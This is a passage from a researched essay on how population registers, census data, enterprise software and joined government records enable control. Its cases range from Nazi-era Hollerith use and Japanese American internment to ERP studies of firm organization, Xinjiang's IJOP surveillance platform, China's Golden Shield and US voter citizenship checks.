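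Warsaw may have been an exception to the lack of machines. The Germans ordered a census of the city's Jews in October 1939 and processed it within two days, probably with Hollerith equipment. Friedländer thinks they used the results to limit food supplies and conscript forced labor. The deportations began in July 1942, at 6,000 people a day, but the Jewish police who had to round people up did not need alphabetical lists.

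Black's argument also covers the trains and the camps. The historian David Cesarani, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, accepts that Hollerith machines helped to run both, but says they only sped up the processing of data that people had already collected. The railroads used punched cards, but this does not show that they needed the cards to run the trains.

The camp system provides clearer evidence of what the machines added. Its headquarters introduced them in 1942 to track living prisoners and their skills. If a camp needed tailors, the SS could find tailors anywhere in the system and have them sent there. The machines helped one office centrally control forced labor across many sites, although the same office relied on paper records to select people for killing.

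Friedländer and Cesarani accept much of what Black found about IBM's conduct. Thomas Watson, who ran the company, pursued the German market despite the persecution, and Cesarani is shocked by the evidence that IBM in America kept supplying cards for use in Nazi Europe. IBM could be complicit in the Nazis' crimes even if those crimes would have gone ahead without its products.

### The Dutch register

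Black also compares the Netherlands, where 73% of Jews died, with France, where about 25% did. He argues that the Netherlands had a well-established network of Hollerith machines, while in France the official in charge, René Carmille, sabotaged them. Friedländer objects that foreign Jews in France were far more likely to be deported than French ones. If a lack of lists had been the main protection, it should have protected both groups. Cesarani adds that the two occupations differed in character, terrain and timing.

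*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) gives more weight to the Dutch population register than to the punched-card machines. It is also less admiring of Carmille, and lists him among the heads of statistical agencies who used the occupation to propose large new data collections. He may have first promoted a register and later obstructed its use.

The Dutch had built their register before the German invasion. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, a former head of the registration office, praised the new system for following each person "from cradle to grave" and for simplifying municipal administration and social research. By early 1941 his successor, J. L. Lentz, had adapted it to produce registers of Jews and Roma. Together with identity cards, these played an important part in the arrests that came before deportation.

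Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson consider the best explanation to be that most Dutch Jews had registered, while the refugees had tended to avoid registering. Registration might not account for the whole difference, because the refugees had already fled once and may also have been quicker to hide. Still, this comparison is better than the one with France because both groups lived in the same country under the same occupation. It is evidence that the list was dangerous regardless of how officials sorted it.

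### American census data and internment

The United States used its census against Japanese Americans, mostly through local counts rather than names. Seltzer and Anderson call such counts "mesodata" when the areas are small enough to guide work on the ground, and call data that identify individuals "microdata". Two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the Census Bureau released its first special figures on people of Japanese ancestry, drawn from the race question in the 1940 census. In January 1942 it gave the military a count for each census tract. It also provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. Calvert Dedrick, one of the bureau's most senior technical staff, went to San Francisco to help with the evacuation and internment.

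According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the agency used updated versions of Hollerith's machines until the 1950s. Having the cards already punched probably helped it produce these new tables so quickly. Even without names, an army can use a count of the people on a block to plan how many soldiers, buses and beds it needs, and then order the residents to report.

For decades the Bureau denied that it had also handed over names. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reported that in 2007 Seltzer and Anderson found government memos showing that it had. On August 4, 1943, the Treasury Secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the Bureau supplied them seven days later. Seltzer took the speed as a sign that such requests were routine. But the memos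 do not show that the army used names from the census to intern people, because those about Japanese Americans concern only Washington and were written after the mass removals on the West Coast had ended.

The disclosure was legal because the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 had suspended the confidentiality of census data. The Bureau had helped lobby for the act, according to Seltzer and Anderson's research as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2007). Before the bill reached Congress, the Bureau's director had already indicated he was willing to ignore the existing law so that defense officials could check confidential information on individual Japanese Americans.

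### Lists without machines

Authorities could control people individually with much simpler tools. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in 1884, six years before Hollerith's census, the US Army gave each Apache man a brass tag that he had to wear at all times. Its shape showed his tribe, and a letter and number identified him and his band. An officer looking for deer poachers once walked along a line of men and picked out the ones he wanted by reading only their tags.

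In Rwanda, the Belgian colonial administration used a population register in the 1930s to help fix people's identities as Hutu or Tutsi, which had until then been somewhat vague categories. The register was still running in April 1994. Local offices sent the capital monthly reports of each area's population by ethnicity, along with lists of births, deaths and moves. The organizers of the genocide used the register's information to plan the killing and help carry it out, though Seltzer and Anderson caution that nobody had yet worked out its role in detail.

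Lentz and the Rwandan authorities needed no new technology to use administrative records against the people listed in them. Pension records could be used the same way. Social Security's punched cards linked workers to their employers, so an official with a list of names could have used them to find out where those people worked.

After the war, the Dutch government removed religion from its census and population register, and deliberately kept the register decentralized. This made the data less useful for research and administration. But not recording information protects people better than promising to keep it confidential, because a later government or an occupying army can break the promise.

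## Enterprise software and the large company

Punched-card machines usually did one job for one office, such as billing or payroll. Companies that replaced them with computers often kept this arrangement, so the sales, warehouse, production and accounts departments each had its own record of the same business. ERP software gives them one shared record.

### One order, before and after

Suppose a college orders 200 desks from a furniture maker whose departments have no shared system. The sales clerk phones the warehouse and hears that it has 120 desks. Neither knows that another clerk has promised 50 of them to a hotel. The production planner therefore schedules only 80 more, and learns about the hotel when the warehouse runs short. The accounts department retypes the order for the invoice, and notices only after the truck has left that the college never paid for its last delivery. If the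 college changes its order to 220 desks, somebody has to correct the number in four places.

With an ERP system, the clerk enters the order once. The software first checks whether the college has unpaid bills. It then reserves the 70 available desks and schedules production of the other 130. Those need 520 legs, and the factory has 400, so the software drafts a purchase order for 120 more. When the warehouse scans the desks onto the truck, the software reduces the stock, issues the invoice and makes the double entries in the accounts. The factory's manager and a director at headquarters can both look up the order at any stage.

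The savings from a common format grow with the company, while typing an order once instead of four times saves the same amount per order at any size. If ten factories keep records in their own formats and all trade parts with one another, their staff may have to reconcile records between 45 pairs of factories. With twenty factories, there are 190 pairs. In a shared system, each factory only has to convert its records to the common format, so twenty factories need twenty conversions. Doubling the number of factories then doubles the work instead of roughly quadrupling it, which makes ERP a good candidate for a capability that lets companies grow larger.

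Enterprise software requires every factory in a company to describe its business in the same way. If a factory has always let one trusted customer pay late, the software may block that customer's next order until someone authorizes an exception. A mistake in the shared system, such as a wrong parts list, can also disrupt every factory that makes the product.

Five former IBM engineers founded SAP, the leading enterprise resource planning (ERP) company, in Germany in 1972. ERP systems spread quickly in the 1990s. By 2001 more than 40% of American businesses with revenues above $1 billion had one, according to *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2020).

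### Cookies and discount stores

Two American retailers built their own systems. Debbi Fields, who founded Mrs. Fields Cookies, at first refused to open a second shop. Her husband Randy told the food-industry website Perishable Pundit that she did not trust employees to care as much about quality as she did, or to know how much to bake. "Debbi wanted Debbi in every store," he said. He had a background in artificial intelligence and decision theory, and thought software could reproduce some of her judgment.

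In the 1980s the company put a personal computer in each shop. The software used the shop's past sales to work out when the manager should bake and how many staff to call in. For example, if a shop usually sold 60 cookies between two and three o'clock on a weekday, the software could schedule a batch for shortly before two. In *Starbucks*, a business-school case on technology in retail, Allen (1995) described Mrs. Fields as perhaps the greatest source of ideas for automating shops.

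The system could apply only the part of Debbi Fields's knowledge that she and her husband could state as rules. A shop computer of the 1980s could not tell by touch that dough was wrong, as she might. But a rule about batch sizes costs little more to use in 500 shops than in five. For decisions the rules covered, she no longer had to visit a shop or find a manager whose judgment she trusted.

In 1987 Walmart completed a satellite network that carried data and voice between its stores and its head office in Arkansas. From 1991 its Retail Link system let suppliers look up sales and stock levels of their own products. A soap maker, for example, could see that a store in Tulsa was running low on its soap and arrange a delivery before a Walmart buyer noticed.

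Retail Link made it easier for Walmart to grow as a retailer without manufacturing products such as soap itself. Coase's caution applies here because the same technology lowered both the cost of running many stores and the cost of buying from other firms.

Walmart's market share rose from 9% in 1987 to 30% around 2000, according to research cited by Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues in *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (2023). They credit the company's computerized supply chain, which let it copy its way of working from store to store. But Walmart had other advantages, including cheap sites in small towns, and nobody can observe how it would have grown without that system.

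### The cost of knowing and the cost of asking

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013; published in *Management Science* in 2014) argues that computers affect organizations in two opposite ways. They move decisions down the hierarchy by making information easier to get, and up by making communication easier. For example, nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because they have better information at hand. An ambassador a century ago could decide matters of war and peace because asking his government took too long, but today he can ask, and mostly follows instructions.

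Their model simplifies Garicano's earlier account of hierarchy, in which subordinates handle common problems and pass the rest to their superiors. A subordinate can either learn to solve a kind of problem or ask a superior each time it comes up, and learning is the better choice only when the problem is common.

A hypothetical factory manager can learn to make any one kind of decision well for $5,000 a year, including the time she spends gathering the facts. Each question to headquarters costs $200. The table shows what she would spend on questions in a year at $200 each and at $100 each.

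| Decision | Times a year | Asking at $200 | Asking at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a worker | 60 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Changing a supplier | 40 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Buying a machine | 20 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Launching a product | 5 | $1,000 | $500 |

At the start, she decides on hiring and suppliers herself and asks about machines and products, because this is cheaper. If an ERP system halves the cost of knowing to $2,500, she also decides on machines. If an intranet (a private network within the company) halves the cost of asking instead, she decides only on hiring. If the company installs both, she makes the same decisions as at the start.

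The number of factories that headquarters can supervise also changes. Suppose its staff have time for 500 questions a year. At first, each factory sends 25, so headquarters can supervise 20 factories. With ERP, each sends only 5, so headquarters can supervise 100. With the intranet, each sends 65 but a question takes half as long, so headquarters can supervise only 15. If the intranet had cut the time per question by only a quarter, the manager would have kept the decisions about suppliers, and headquarters could have supervised 26 factories. The model predicts that ERP widens the span of control, but makes no firm prediction for intranets.

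### What happened in the factories

To test the model, Bloom and colleagues used telephone interviews from 2006 with the managers of manufacturing plants in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. The firms had 50 to 5,000 employees. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers did not know how well the firms were performing. Bloom and colleagues matched 950 of these firms to a commercial database of the hardware and software at each site.

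They measured a plant manager's autonomy with four questions. They asked how much she could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a product, and sales and marketing. They scored each of the last three from 1 if headquarters made all the decisions to 5 if the plant manager did, then put all four answers on a common scale and averaged them. To measure workers' autonomy, they asked who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks. They also counted how many people reported directly to the plant manager.

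Plant managers in firms with ERP had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than those in similar firms without it, while those in firms with an intranet had 0.19 standard deviations less. If the scores follow a bell curve, a manager in the middle of the ranking would move to about the 58th percentile with ERP and about the 43rd with an intranet. The margins of error are wide, and the true figure for ERP could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36. The number of computers per employee had no clear effect, as the model predicts for equipment that makes it easier both to find information and to ask others for it.

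The information technology studied on the shop floor was software for designing parts and controlling machines. Plants with this software were about 10 percentage points more likely to have workers who controlled both their pace and their tasks, as workers did in 8% of all plants. Plant managers at these sites also had about 28% more direct reports. But only about 3% of the sample had the software, so these results depend on few plants. Intranets had no statistically clear effect on workers' autonomy or on the number of direct reports.

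Bloom and colleagues consider the effects economically important. They calculate that a 60% increase in ERP use, roughly the gap in IT investment between Europe and the United States, would raise plant managers' autonomy by 0.04 standard deviations, as much as a 38% increase in the share of graduates among employees. But 0.04 standard deviations is a small change, so the comparison may mainly show that education has a weak effect on autonomy.

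The best evidence for the theory is that ERP and intranets had opposite effects, with ERP giving plant managers more autonomy and intranets giving them less. Both should have increased autonomy if they mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, and both should have reduced it if they mainly helped headquarters learn about the plants. A hidden cause, such as good management, could explain the results only if it encouraged ERP in decentralized firms and intranets in centralized ones, even though firms with one tended to have the other too. The results hardly changed when Bloom and colleagues accounted for managers' bonuses, or compared firms in one industry with firms in several.

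### Distance from Walldorf

But the survey took place only once, so Bloom and colleagues could not observe how firms changed after installing ERP. Firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been more willing to buy it, so they looked for instruments, which are outside factors that influence whether a firm adopts a technology but should not otherwise affect its organization.

The study used distance from SAP's headquarters in Walldorf as an instrument for ERP use. New technologies often spread first among a company's neighbors, and continental European firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP. Distance predicted the use of SAP's products but not of its competitors', and it did not predict firm size or the use of intranets. This makes it less likely that the region around Walldorf simply had more modern firms.

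To estimate the effect of intranets, the researchers used differences between countries in the price of leased telephone lines. Prices differed partly because some governments had opened their telecommunications markets sooner. High prices should discourage intranets most in industries that rely on them heavily. In those industries, plant managers had more autonomy in countries where lines were expensive, such as Poland, than in countries where they were cheap, such as Sweden.

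Both instruments support the original results, but they also give implausibly large effects. The estimate for ERP rises about tenfold, from 0.19 to 1.88 standard deviations. It comes from only 161 firms, and distance predicts ERP use only weakly. By a common rule of thumb, the test statistic for the link between an instrument and the technology should be at least 10. It is about 5 for distance and about 3 for leased-line prices, and the resulting estimate for intranets is significant only at the 10% level. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the instruments are less powerful than they would like. The instruments show that the direction of the effect is probably right, but not how large it is.

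### Why cookie shops differed from factories

ERP gave factory managers more say by giving them information, while the computers at Mrs. Fields took decisions away from shop managers. In an example from Bloom and colleagues, a fire closes the firm that supplies filters to a factory making car exhausts. The factory's manager can use ERP to see how many filters are left and which customers are waiting, then decide for herself how to reschedule production and find another supplier.

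A Mrs. Fields manager could in effect ask Debbi Fields how much to bake at every hour of the day. Because he could get an answer with almost no effort, rather than facts to work from, he had little reason to learn to judge it himself. Walmart's satellite network was a communication technology in the ordinary sense, and should also have made it easier for headquarters to decide for the stores. Retail Link, by contrast, gave suppliers facts that let them make decisions Walmart's buyers would otherwise have made.

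The decisions also differed. A chain's shops are much alike, so headquarters can write one rule and use it hundreds of times. But the decision to buy a new press depends on the state of one factory, and a rule written elsewhere is less likely to fit. Software should therefore centralize decisions most where an organization has many similar units that face the same routine choices.

ERP may also have given headquarters more control than the survey could detect, because the interviews asked who made decisions, not whether headquarters could watch the results and step in. When other researchers surveyed IT managers at German and Polish manufacturers, about three quarters agreed that ERP gave top management more and better information. Only about a third agreed that it helped top management send information and directives faster. Bloom and colleagues use this to show that ERP is mainly an information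 technology, but it also means directors could see more of what the plants were doing.

Economic theory suggests that the effect of monitoring depends on what the center can observe. If it can measure results well, it can let subordinates choose their own methods and reward them for success, but if it can watch the work itself, it has less need to delegate. Bloom and colleagues cite research on American trucking, where on-board computers let companies check how carefully drivers drove, and companies then brought more of the driving in-house and delegated less.

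### Did information technology make firms larger?

Many researchers once expected computers to shrink firms by making it easier to buy from outsiders, and early studies seemed to support this. In one, IT investment in the United States between 1976 and 1989 preceded falls in average firm size. In another, of 549 large companies, heavier users of IT did less of their production in-house. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who review this work, think the trend reversed because ERP and similar systems cut the cost of coordinating within a firm faster than the cost of dealing with other firms. This explanation fits Coase's reasoning, but they offered it after the reversal had already happened.

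In one model, a firm uses IT to copy the methods of its best branch to the others. Suppose three branches produce an item for $10, $12 and $14. If IT halves the gap between each branch and the best one, the costs become $10, $11 and $12. The firm pays for the system once, so it gains more if it has more branches to improve. Cheaper production also makes it profitable to open branches in more places.

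In the model, the overhead of running branches in many cities rises faster and faster with their number, whether or not the firm invests in IT. A firm that invests in IT expands because each branch earns more, so it can afford more overhead. Even if IT leads firms to open branches, then, this does not prove that it slowed the rise of coordination costs.

To test the model, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used confidential Census Bureau surveys of about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013, excluding 2012. The average firm had 3,850 employees, 77 sites and annual sales of over $1 billion, so the sample leans toward large companies. The table shows how sales and employment changed when a firm spent 1% more on IT per worker, as estimated by four methods. The employment figures are for the following year.

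| Method | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Following each firm over time | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Changes over one year | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Changes over five years | 0.02% | No clear effect |
| Instrument based on desk jobs | 0.65% | No clear effect |

Sales grew more than employment by every method, a pattern that Brynjolfsson and colleagues call "scale without mass". A 1% increase in IT spending was associated with 0.03% more sites and about the same increase in the number of postal districts where the firm operated. The effect on sales was larger for bigger firms and clearly above zero only for them.

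The sales result is partly about productivity, because the main estimates hold the number of employees constant. They show that firms that spend more on IT sell more than expected for their number of employees. An office that handles twice as many insurance policies with the same staff has grown only in transactions.

The estimates also vary too much to show reliably how large the effect is. The largest estimate uses the share of each industry's jobs that people do sitting down, on the theory that industries with many desk workers adopted computers earlier. This share predicts IT spending well, but banks and software companies differ from restaurants in many ways besides their computers, and some of those differences could also raise sales per worker.

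Brynjolfsson and colleagues then compared 815 industries and found that sales became more concentrated in the largest firms where IT spending grew faster between 2004 and 2013. If an industry's IT spending doubled, a standard index of concentration rose by about 6%. But differences in IT growth account for only 1.5% of the variation in how concentration changed. Employment became concentrated to about the same extent as sales, which does not fit well with the idea that firms grew without adding staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect AI to increase concentration further in the long run, because large firms have more data, money and specialists.

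Small firms may benefit more from technology that they can rent, because a firm that rents computing by the hour does not need many branches to spread the cost of its own system. *Scaling up to the cloud* (2024) found that industries where more firms used cloud services looked more concentrated at first. After adjusting for differences such as spending on research and other technology, it found that these industries were less concentrated and that cloud use seemed to go with relatively faster growth among small firms.

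### French firms and the price of computers

Large firms might also buy more IT because they are already large. *Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2024), the published version of the French study, examines this possibility. It uses data on French firms' investments in hardware and software, mostly from 1995 to 2007. Within the same industry, larger firms used more IT relative to their labor and other equipment. This held for both firms with a few workers and multinationals with thousands, whether the researchers measured size by sales, staff, number of plants or depth of hierarchy.

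They also found that exporters whose foreign markets grew for reasons outside their control used more IT relative to other inputs as they expanded. This suggests that growth itself leads firms to use more IT. Simple comparisons of large and small firms are therefore weaker evidence that computers make firms grow, since large firms would have more computers even if computers hadn't helped them grow.

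Lashkari and colleagues argue that firms need more IT as they grow because it helps them cope with the difficulty of organizing on a large scale. They write that machines improve particular production tasks, whereas systems such as ERP coordinate many different ones. In their model, a firm's ratio of IT to other inputs is proportional to its output raised to the power ε(1 − σ), where ε measures how strongly the need for IT grows with size and σ measures how easily IT and other inputs can replace each other. In the 2020 draft, ε is about 0.4 and σ is 0.23. With those values, a firm with ten times the output uses about twice as much IT relative to other inputs.

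Large firms therefore save proportionally more when IT becomes cheaper, so they can cut prices and take customers from smaller firms. In France, the cost of IT equipment relative to other equipment fell by more than half between 1990 and 2015. Lashkari and colleagues put the decline up to 2007 into their model, and it produced about half of the actual increase in concentration.

The figure of one half comes from a simulation, which assumes that the price of IT fell for outside reasons and that the model correctly describes how firms responded. The estimates behind it also changed between drafts. A 2019 draft by Lashkari and colleagues put σ at 0.39 across all industries and 0.48 in manufacturing, while the 2020 draft put it at 0.23 and 0.17. The simulations in both drafts still reproduce about half of the rise in concentration.

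The data do not show why large firms need more IT, either. Coordination is one possible reason. The 2019 draft also suggests that young firms tailor their products to a few customers, while larger ones standardize them, and that standardizing takes a lot of computing. In that case, IT would favor large firms even if it did not help headquarters run them.

### Size and market power

A firm can be large without having much power over prices. A supermarket chain with a thousand stores may face a competitor across the street from every one of them, while the only pharmacy in a remote town can charge more than it could if it had competitors. If a national chain opens in that town, pharmacy sales become more concentrated nationally, but the town's residents have more choice. We cannot tell from national concentration figures like those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues whether a chain grew this way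 or by buying its local competitors.

Higher sales are ambiguous for the same reason, because a firm's revenue can rise when it sells more goods or when it charges more for the same goods. In the American model, a firm that cuts its costs gains market share and keeps a larger margin on each sale, so size and market power increase together. The French model assumes that the markup, the ratio of price to cost, stays constant, so it attributes growth to better production and does not test whether firms also gained power over prices.

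Other evidence from France casts doubt on that assumption. *Diffusion of Broadband Internet and Firm Market Power in Output and Labor* (Hennig and Vidal-Naquet, 2023) uses the staggered rollout of broadband across the country in the early 2000s and finds that firms' markups rose when they got access.

Firms can also use data to work out how much each customer is willing to pay. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026) estimate that advances in data processing raised American productivity by 3.8% to 4.4% over two decades, because firms chose their products and scale of production better. They estimate that welfare rose by only 0.3% to 1.4%, partly because firms spent too much on producing information, which helped them charge customers different prices as well as produce efficiently.

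## Joined government records in Xinjiang and the United States

ERP software lets every department of a company see the same record of an order. Governments can similarly link different agencies' records of the same person if the files share a key, such as a national identity number. The punched-card registers of the 1930s had such numbers too, but combining two registers meant moving and sorting millions of cards. A computer can combine them in minutes and add new entries as they arrive.

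### Three lists and one number

In a hypothetical town of 20,000 people, three offices each keep a list for one month. The bus company lists 300 people who got off at the town hall on the day of a protest. The phone registry lists 400 who registered a new number, and the post office lists 500 who received a parcel from abroad. Most of the bus passengers were shopping, and nobody would learn much about them from any one list.

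If all three lists use identity numbers, a police officer looking for the protest's organizers can score each resident by the number of lists they appear on. The table shows roughly how many residents would get each score if being on one list made a resident no more or less likely to be on the others.

| Points | Residents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18,800 |
| 1 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 | Probably none |

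An officer with time to visit 25 homes can now start with the two dozen people with the highest scores, instead of choosing among 300 bus passengers. The police can screen the whole town without hiring anyone. But the scores in this example are purely the result of chance. A woman with three points may have come home from a year abroad, mailed her belongings ahead, bought a phone and taken the bus into town. Her score shows only that she is unusual, but the officer may treat that as suspicious.

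### What the Xinjiang police collected

Xinjiang, in northwestern China, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The government began detaining them on a huge scale in late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps. The police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose many of the people they investigate. It combines records on residents and sends officials the names of those it flags. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform.

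Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the mobile app that officials use with the platform, and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. They read much of the code and recreated many of the screens, but did not log in or connect to the central system. Their findings therefore reveal much more about the app's instructions to officials on what to ask and report than about how the central system processed the answers.

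The platform links its data to each person's identity number. Officials entered details such as height, blood type, bank accounts, car color and religious status. Other data arrived automatically from cameras, electricity meters and gas stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards before filling up. Some checkpoints had "data doors" that secretly recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones as they walked through.

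Many flags came from comparing one record with another, or with what the system treated as normal.

| Records | What the system flagged |
|---|---|
| Car registration and gas station visits | Someone other than the owner bought gas for the car |
| Phone registration and the phone's user | Someone was using another person's number |
| Electricity readings | A home used an "unusual" amount |
| Border records | Someone had been abroad "too long" |
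| Phone, car and identity card locations | One of them had gone "off-grid" |

The app also listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone or seldom used their front door. Officials also had instructions to investigate people whose family members had gone abroad or taken out a new phone number.

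Most of this needed little artificial intelligence. The app used facial recognition to compare faces with identity photos, but Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to somebody else. A government that can link drivers to car registrations can apply that rule without a sophisticated model. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used more advanced analysis.

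Leaked police bulletins from June 2017 report the results of similar searches. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reported that 1,535 people from Xinjiang had taken foreign citizenship and applied for Chinese visas. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the same command, reported that at least 4,122 people had used one identity card to open and close an account three times or more. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

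### From a flag to a camp

The command's *Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reported that between June 19 and 25 the platform sent local authorities in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The table shows what officials did with these people.

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
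| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

Officials sent 22 people to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, for every person they detained as a criminal suspect. Under the bulletin, officials were to treat people more harshly if those people had several tags or belonged to a group whose members had several. The town with three lists used the same kind of scoring.

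A leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture contradicts Chinese authorities' claim that their systems target terrorists "with precision". According to IFEX, Human Rights Watch's analysis of the list strongly suggests that the vast majority of people the platform flagged were detained for lawful, non-violent behavior. A second leaked database, from Karakax County, covers 311 interned people who had relatives abroad. TheJournal.ie's *New leaks show Uighur community detained in camps because of their religion* (2020) reports that the database also includes information on more than 2,000 of their relatives, neighbors and friends, over six for each detainee.

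Party leaders, not the platform, created the policy of mass detention. An official document said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". But to detain everyone who seemed untrustworthy, officials needed a way to identify those people, and the platform gave them over 24,000 names in a week.

People stayed on the lists after the police released them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after leaving a detention center, then set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall. The police advised him to stay away from public places and explained, "They update the list every day." A change to this list could reach a checkpoint without passing through the layers of staff that weaken orders in Williamson's model.

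### The labor behind the platform

The checkpoints, visits and interrogations required a very large staff. Starting in 2014, Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit and monitor residents at home, about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims. They entered residents' answers into the IJOP app and at least one other app. One official said that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red.

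Officials also had to sort out the platform's mistakes. Bulletin No. 14 reported that some people on the lists had moved away, that phones were registered under false names and that people were using dead people's papers. It described university students and public officials as "difficult to handle" and said local staff had done mediocre work. The app's menus suggest that the platform was poorly connected to the rest of China. When the platform lost track of someone's identity card, an official could select "the person had left Xinjiang" as the explanation, which a national system should already have shown.

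An error could lead to an arrest. An official phoned the mother of a woman named Aylin and asked how long she had had her phone number. She said 11 years, and he told her that she was lying and it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally hung up, then used her son's identity card to buy a new SIM card. Two days later, the authorities detained her and her son for buying the SIM card and using it to call Aylin, who was studying abroad.

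The platform also monitored officials. Its app recorded an officer's location with each report, and let superiors assign tasks and score how well subordinates carried them out. This eased the principal-agent problem, because superiors no longer had to take an officer's word that he had made a visit. Officials also had reason to be afraid, because the same campaign detained officials seen as disloyal, and those from ethnic minorities were at particular risk.

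Joined records made choosing whom to investigate much less work, but did not reduce the work of investigating each person. If the platform flagged twice as many people, officials had to make about twice as many visits. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2019 that the authorities could sustain this work indefinitely, though it expected them to automate more of the data collection. Models that can read messages and reports could also do some of the checking.

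### Do these systems strengthen rulers?

Xinjiang is an extreme case, so researchers have also studied surveillance across China. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) begins with a dictator who does not know which citizens are committed opponents. He can keep other citizens from joining them by spending on benefits for everyone, such as welfare. If surveillance identifies the opponents, he can arrest them instead and has less need to please everyone else.

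Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police program that joined population databases to identity scanners in hotels, stations and internet cafés. For example, if a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the police in his home town, who could stop him before he left. The central government paid for most of the project. China's roughly 3,000 counties finished their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in outcomes in counties that had the system with changes over the same years in counties that did not.

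The first comparison covers 1994 to 2007. After 2005, counties that had completed the first phase spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the trend elsewhere would predict. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in these counties, with no clear effect on education spending.

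The second comparison uses street cameras, which 660 counties piloted in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The pilots added about 0.1 new political prisoners per county each year. The average was 0.13, so the number almost doubled, but the increase was only about 63 arrests a year across all the pilot counties. The result holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression was heaviest.

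The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on arrests. Xu identified the counties that finished early from a list of about 40 prefectures that won ministry awards for their work on the project. Police there may have been unusually ambitious or well funded, and might have spent more anyway. Spending in these counties and the others followed similar trends before 2006, which makes this less likely, but the data end only two years after the first phase. The arrest data cover three waves of cameras and continue for five years after the last one. By 2017, however, police in the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than police in other counties. Xu could not tell whether the police had already caught most of the activists or people had learned to hide.

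Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Their data include 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Protests often die down by themselves, so simply comparing unrest before and after a purchase would overstate the technology's effect. To avoid this, they used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. Good protest weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought the technology than in places that had not.

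The incidents come from a database of news reports, so some of the drop could reflect protests that were no longer reported. The study also found that government purchases helped the companies innovate. MIT's *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* describes this as a cycle in which repression and technical progress support each other.

Both studies suggest that surveillance helps rulers, but they measure its effects locally. County leaders decide much of their own spending, and their careers depend on keeping order. The Golden Shield may therefore have strengthened county leaders against their residents without giving Beijing any more control over those leaders. *State surveillance and collective dissent*, by Nandong, uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can frighten people into silence but can also encourage dissent by giving citizens an opportunity to coordinate.

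### American citizenship records and voter lists

In the 1960s, American officials proposed a computerized national data center that would have combined agencies' files on individuals, probably by Social Security number. The public outcry led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which generally forbids agencies to share a person's records unless an exception applies, such as when the use is compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting them. A 1988 amendment requires written agreements for computer matching and explicitly does not authorize a "national data bank" combining different agencies' records on individuals.

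In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Social Security Administration to help states check whether registered voters were citizens. DHS already ran SAVE, a system that agencies used to check immigrants' status before granting benefits. Democracy Docket's *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database* reports that SAVE previously covered roughly 26.5 million people.

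According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the agencies signed an agreement on May 15, 2025, and launched the expanded system a week later. The system now covered citizens born in the United States and drew on the Social Security master file, which holds names, Social Security numbers, birthplaces and indicators of citizenship. States could also search for many people at once.

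Even a small error rate produces many mistakes in a bulk search. If a system wrongly flags one voter in a thousand, a state that checks ten million voters will flag 10,000 by mistake. The Washington Times (2026) reports testimony that in Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters flagged by SAVE had already proved their citizenship. Some members of the groups that sued lost their registrations because the system wrongly identified them as non-citizens.

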